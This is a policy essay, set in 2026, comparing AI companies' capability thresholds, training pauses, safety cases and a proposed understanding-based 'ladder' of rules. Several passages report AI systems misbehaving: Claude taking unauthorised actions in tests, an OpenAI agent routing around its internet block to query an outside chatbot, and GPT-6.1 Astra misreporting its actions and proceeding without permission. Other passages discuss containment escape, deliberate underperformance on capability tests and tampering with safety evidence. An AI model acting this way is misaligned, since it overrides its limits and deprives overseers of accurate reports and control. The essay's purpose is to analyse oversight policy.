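Anthropic also added thresholds during this period, including one in 2025 for models that could help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons. The 2024 change looks like learning. The last change is harder to defend, because Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by citing competition and politics, without new evidence that such a model was safe. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, similar to the one that crossing the old threshold would have required.

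Karnofsky suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Frequency alone is a poor measure, since Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework in under three years and critics object to some of the changes. A stricter rule would apply any loosened threshold only to models that the company has not yet started training. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have learned from experience, but it could not have relaxed its security standard for Claude Opus 4 in the days before the model's release.

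### What made companies stop in 2026?

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, usually for reasons that they had not written down in advance.

| Stop | What prompted it | Did a written capability threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August:** two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Partly |
| **OpenAI, from August:** Astra work that missed the stricter security standard | A possible "Critical" rating for hacking | Yes |
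| **Anthropic, summer:** some training | Unauthorised actions by Claude in tests | No |
| **OpenAI, September:** training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's route to the internet | No |
| **Anthropic, November to January:** pretraining of its next model | The company's judgement | No |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures. After the break-in, the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each one before resuming it. A significant number of the Astra runs it had paused over the possible "Critical" rating were still on hold on 18 August, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity.

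This is the best evidence that a written threshold can interrupt work at a company under commercial pressure, but it is limited because OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning about its hacking ability and was already rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's first pause followed incidents too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations, and that both still wanted to avoid losing customers to a more capable rival.

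OpenAI's September pause in training followed an exercise in which an agent was supposed to identify a blogger using only a stored copy of the web. The agent found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert.

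In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that turned out to be false, the company stopped other work that might have the same gap. The stop followed the logic of a threshold rule, in which a developer may not continue without a working safeguard, although no capability threshold was involved. Training restarted on 1 October with no live internet access.

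*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks would have at the old pace. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

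Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It is less clear how much the delay hurt the company. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement.

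An earlier stop may have set a company back the most. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. On 30 November Anthropic also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company without a binding promise may still accept a real loss, but nobody can hold it to the decision or tell it when the work is good enough to resume. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees they will.

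### Would an absolute rule hold better?

No government has adopted an absolute rule, so nobody has seen whether one would hold when following it required a major sacrifice. In the United States, the Sanders and Casar bill faces a president who wants to encourage superintelligence, though his administration is more open to checks on how companies build it. Amodei credits the White House with an incident hotline with China, and with an accord that supports placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

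Public opinion is much closer to the ban's supporters, who can point to the 64 percent in the Future of Life Institute's survey. But that support was easy to express, because the question did not ask people to give up a particular medicine or accept a Chinese lead.

The Democratic victory in the November 2026 elections gives the bill's sponsors a better chance of hearings and perhaps a vote. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A ban therefore needs either substantial Republican support or a different president.

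A law based on capability thresholds would also need the president's signature, but it has powerful supporters. Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI has proposed its own industry-wide thresholds. A law that the largest developers help write could be lenient, but it is more likely to pass soon.

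Supporters of a ban can reply that a simple rule would be worth the wait, because it would be easier to enforce and harder to reinterpret. They are partly right. A company's leaders can revise a voluntary policy with their board's approval, while Congress would have to amend a ban by a public vote. A cap on training computation would also be easier to check than a list of dangerous abilities and adequate safeguards.

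The word "superintelligence" is much less firmly defined, and Sanders and Casar had already narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. A government under pressure could keep a ban in law but decide that the next model fell just outside it. If the ban can be lifted once scientists agree, the same government could also appoint the experts who decide whether they do.

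Competition would put at least as much pressure on a ban as it put on Anthropic. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the difficult part is getting rival states to join an institution when they may lose an advantage by doing so. Some of the strongest advocates of stopping plan for the possibility that negotiations fail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Anthropic's old policy had a similar escape clause, but Lifland's plan involves a far greater effort to reach an agreement first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the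 frontier*, compares the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the only safe response is to stop the car.

The two rules also require sacrifices at different times. A company that adopts thresholds gives up little until a model gets close to one, and by then it has money and customers to lose. Lawmakers considering a ban have to defend much of the sacrifice before they pass it. That makes a ban harder to adopt, but a country that had already accepted the sacrifice might be less surprised by it later.

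## Can understanding be the safeguard that high capability requires?

A rule that combined capability thresholds with a requirement for understanding would impose the sacrifice gradually. Hubinger suggested such a rule in 2023, when he proposed making tests of understanding stricter as models became more capable. A developer would have to show only a little understanding of a modest model, and it would find out whether the science was keeping up long before it reached superintelligence.

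Put formally, each capability threshold Tᵢ gets a test of understanding, Uᵢ, as well as its ordinary safeguard, Sᵢ:

> A developer may train or use M if and only if, for every threshold Tᵢ that M has crossed, safeguard Sᵢ is in place and the developer has passed Uᵢ.

If the top threshold is superintelligence and its test is the release condition, the combined rule becomes absolute at that threshold. A model should pass the test only if the explanation gives good reason to think the model is safe.

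### A ladder with four steps

The following ladder is an illustration, not anyone's policy.

| Step | What the model can do | What the developer must be able to explain | Can anyone do this today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Useful work, but nothing that seriously helps with weapons, hacking or AI research | Why the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability | Mostly |
| **2** | Help a novice make a weapon, or break into well-protected systems | What makes the model refuse, and which requests could get past the refusal | Partly |
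| **3** | Greatly speed up the company's own AI research, or sabotage it | Why the model behaves well in tests, and which hidden flaws its training could have produced | No |
| **4** | Outperform people at almost everything | Why good behaviour would carry over to situations that nobody can test safely | No |

Suppose a company on step 2 says its model refuses to help with weapons because it recognises what the user is trying to make, however the request is worded. Examiners could write 200 requests that disguise the aim, have the company predict which ones the model will refuse, and then test the model on them. If the company predicts badly, it fails, even if its filters catch every request.

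A company that can't explain a refusal probably can't explain why a much more capable model behaves well, and it is safer to discover this at step 2 than at step 4. That is the reason for being strict even though the filters would still protect the public.

If the ladder were applied strictly, Anthropic would have to stop today. Meeting its own threshold for automated research would put it on step 3, which requires an explanation that nobody can yet give.

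### How safety arguments change as models improve

Safety cases lead towards the same kind of rule. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer would argue that the probability of a catastrophe over some period was below an agreed limit, such as 0.1 percent. It could do so in three main ways:

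- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the model might cause one if left alone, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model is capable of causing one, but it reliably behaves as intended.

A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by showing that it fails harmless substitute tasks even after training on them. That argument no longer holds once the model succeeds. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI could hardly still argue that the model was incapable of serious hacking.

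A control argument assumes that some users and some copies of the model will follow the most harmful plan available to them. A red team has to find those plans and show that the restrictions defeat them, which becomes difficult once the model can think of better plans than the red team can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one response, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of their own containment. This helps only if those models try their best, so the control argument then depends partly on trusting them.

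Monitoring is also getting harder. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful AI. Monitoring and reading the model's written reasoning were among the three rated best overall. But Astra is too capable at hacking for the inability argument to hold there, and its written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which weakens the control argument too.

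That leaves trustworthiness, which a good test record isn't enough to establish. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, while a billion requests from users would produce about 1,000 failures. Users may also put the model in situations unlike any of the tests.

A developer therefore needs some reason to expect good behaviour to continue. Clymer and colleagues suggest either showing that the model isn't just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave or finding out whether it internally represents its own actions as harmful. Either would be a form of understanding, and they expect both to need fundamental research advances.

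For still more powerful systems, they consider asking AI advisers whether other AIs are safe. But somebody would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy, so people would still need to understand at least those advisers.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that only inability arguments had reasonably well-established methods, and that nobody had tested the alternatives under real pressure. The stakes will probably be higher by the time developers rely on those alternatives.

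### OpenAI adopts safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models complex in new ways. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and incident investigations. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says they include tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, recording dissent before a run, and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

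By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release to outsiders. During research, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sealed environments and monitoring. As more people get access, the model's alignment matters more.

This resembles the progression that Clymer and colleagues describe, but much of the extra evidence is needed when access widens. A very capable model could stay in the research stage with weak evidence of alignment as long as the company thought its containment was strong enough. With a superintelligence in training, the company would be relying on control when control is weakest.

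Evidence about alignment has already changed some of OpenAI's decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI could see that the model behaved badly without knowing why, but if it had behaved well, the company would have needed some way to tell whether to trust that behavior.

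Feakins and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and sketches of AI safety cases, and found that these mostly focused on justifying a finished model. In effect, the developer argues that a system is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines, for instance by simulating collisions with birds, but they also base their safety arguments on the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to explain how their choices before and during training reduced the danger. They warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

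They also found weak steps in the arguments. One sketch claimed that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and attached evidence, but did not explain why the evidence established this.

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the main criticism because they apply during training, but they start with reinforcement learning, after pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines are worth following, but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

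### What current proposals would require

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal closest to Hubinger's. On 22 November 2026, according to Mint's *Explained*, he suggested that developers promise not to cross shared capability limits until their ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone. A possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI proposed that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model.

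A monitor might catch harmful actions without anyone knowing why the model attempted them, so this milestone could turn out to be a control argument rather than a test of understanding. The plan also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

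Pachocki acknowledges problems with perplexity, the proposed measure of capability. Letting a model reason step by step can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. Companies also calculate the score on different collections of text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 (lower is better). If a change of about 0.2 represents that much progress, small differences between companies' methods could determine which companies are judged to have crossed a limit.

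Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry also become more demanding as models improve. For an AI that might be able to sabotage a company from inside, the developer can at first base its safety argument largely on the model's limitations. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage people.

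At the highest threshold, automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument for three conclusions:

- Outsiders, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the models or stealing their weights.
- Malicious insiders will not gain much ability to cause one either, even if they include the chief executive.
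- The models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The last condition nearly requires understanding, but its second half lets a developer rely on strong controls instead. Anthropic adds that AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis by then, so developers should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence. It also wants third parties to judge whether the arguments are good enough.

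Amodei's outline for legislation is less specific about what developers would have to know. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, sets out his five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests.
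3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The authorities can block training or use when capability passes set levels without matching progress in safety and security.

The fifth principle would apply to building models as well as releasing them, which makes it stronger than most company promises. But better filters and locks could count as "safety and security", so a developer might satisfy the principle without understanding its model any better. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

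Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but asks who would audit them, since a company could game a report. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. These are serious problems for a joined rule, because examiners who can't see inside a company can't tell whether its explanations are any good.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a different plan for automated research. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that governments prepare thresholds for when such research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

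Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would impose little burden if automated research turned out to be harmless and that would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. For example, they want companies to share more about how far they have automated their research, and Congress to require reports on incidents and risk management.

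| Proposal | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Does it require understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's common limits** | Perplexity and other tests | Reach a milestone, at first in monitoring | Perhaps, but monitoring may be enough |
| **Anthropic's recommendations** | Described abilities, up to automated research | Make a strong argument that the risk is low | Only if other controls fall short |
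| **Amodei's fifth principle** | Capability past set levels | Match it with progress in safety and security | Not necessarily |
| **Institute for Progress** | A threshold for automated research | Respond to incentives to shift resources | No, but the shift could help to produce it |

The Institute for Progress's plan could produce some of the knowledge that the other proposals would require. But under that plan, a company that crossed the capability threshold could move some of its researchers to this work and continue development. A rule that combined the two preconditions would make the company wait until the research had succeeded.

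### Two uncertain measurements

A joined rule can give the wrong answer if either of its tests is wrong. Let a be the chance that capability tests place a model one step too low, where its developer can easily pass the test of understanding. Let b be the chance that a developer without the necessary understanding passes the test for the correct step anyway. If the two errors are independent, the chance of wrongly giving that developer permission is:

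> a + (1 − a)b

If a is 10 percent and b is 20 percent, the chance of wrong permission is 28 percent. Regulators could reduce it by requiring the explanation for the step above the one the model seems to have reached. Capability tests would then have to place the model two steps too low to cause the same error. If that happens only 1 percent of the time, the chance of wrong permission falls to about 21 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the test of understanding, and a wider margin on capability can't reduce it.

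The errors may not be independent either. If a model deliberately did badly on capability tests, its developer would have to pass only an easier test of understanding, when the harder one might have exposed the deception. Even step 1 of the ladder therefore requires the developer to explain why its tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. Regulators could also set harder tests of understanding at random, whatever step a model seemed to have reached.

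An absolute rule doesn't avoid these errors, because someone still has to recognise a superhuman system and judge whether the release condition holds. The ladder at least lets examiners practise while mistakes are survivable. If a developer passes step 2 and its model then fails in a way the explanation had ruled out, the examiners learn that their test was too easy, though they may still learn too little about step 4.

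### Who defines the top step, and when?

Policy writers may put off the hardest definition until a company is about to need it, as Anthropic did with its fourth safety level. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. The company reached the highest threshold in this version four months after it took effect.

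Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because a detailed standard written too early may require the wrong things. Its researchers have also written that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, so demanding one at the top step could amount to a permanent ban.

The drafters could deal with this by deciding in advance what happens if a definition is missing. Under the joined rule, nobody can pass a test that doesn't exist, so if the top step has no definition, nobody should be allowed to build. Companies would then have a reason to help define it early, but also to press for a definition that is easy to meet, so someone else should have the final say.

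### Does the ladder lead to the edge?

Supporters of an absolute rule object that a ladder encourages developers to keep building stronger models, since every pass would permit one. The last model allowed before superintelligence might need only better tools or a little more training to become superhuman. Common Dreams reports that Casar responded to Amodei's outline by insisting that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

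However, a ban on superintelligence alone lets developers reach that point sooner. Suppose developers could reach one new step of the ladder each year. Suppose also that the four explanations would take one, one, three and ten years, and that researchers have to finish each before starting the next:

| | Step 3 models arrive | Superintelligence may arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on superintelligence until researchers understand it** | Year 3 | Year 15 |
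| **Joined rule** | Year 5 | Year 15 |

The ban leaves the world with step 3 models for 12 years before superintelligence, two of them before anyone can explain those models. The joined rule shortens the period to ten years and requires the explanation first. (This assumes that research goes equally fast under both rules. Earlier access to step 3 models might speed it up.)

The objection is stronger from people who would also cap training far below the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues would stop new models well short of today's frontier, so developers would never get close to step 4. Under the joined rule, a company that passed step 3 would have powerful models, many chips and customers waiting for the next release. It could put heavy pressure on whoever judged the final explanation, even though lessons from step 3 might not carry over to step 4.

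Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by requiring a separate vote before anyone attempted step 4, so that the usual examiners would not make the final decision. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly requires public support as well as scientific consensus.
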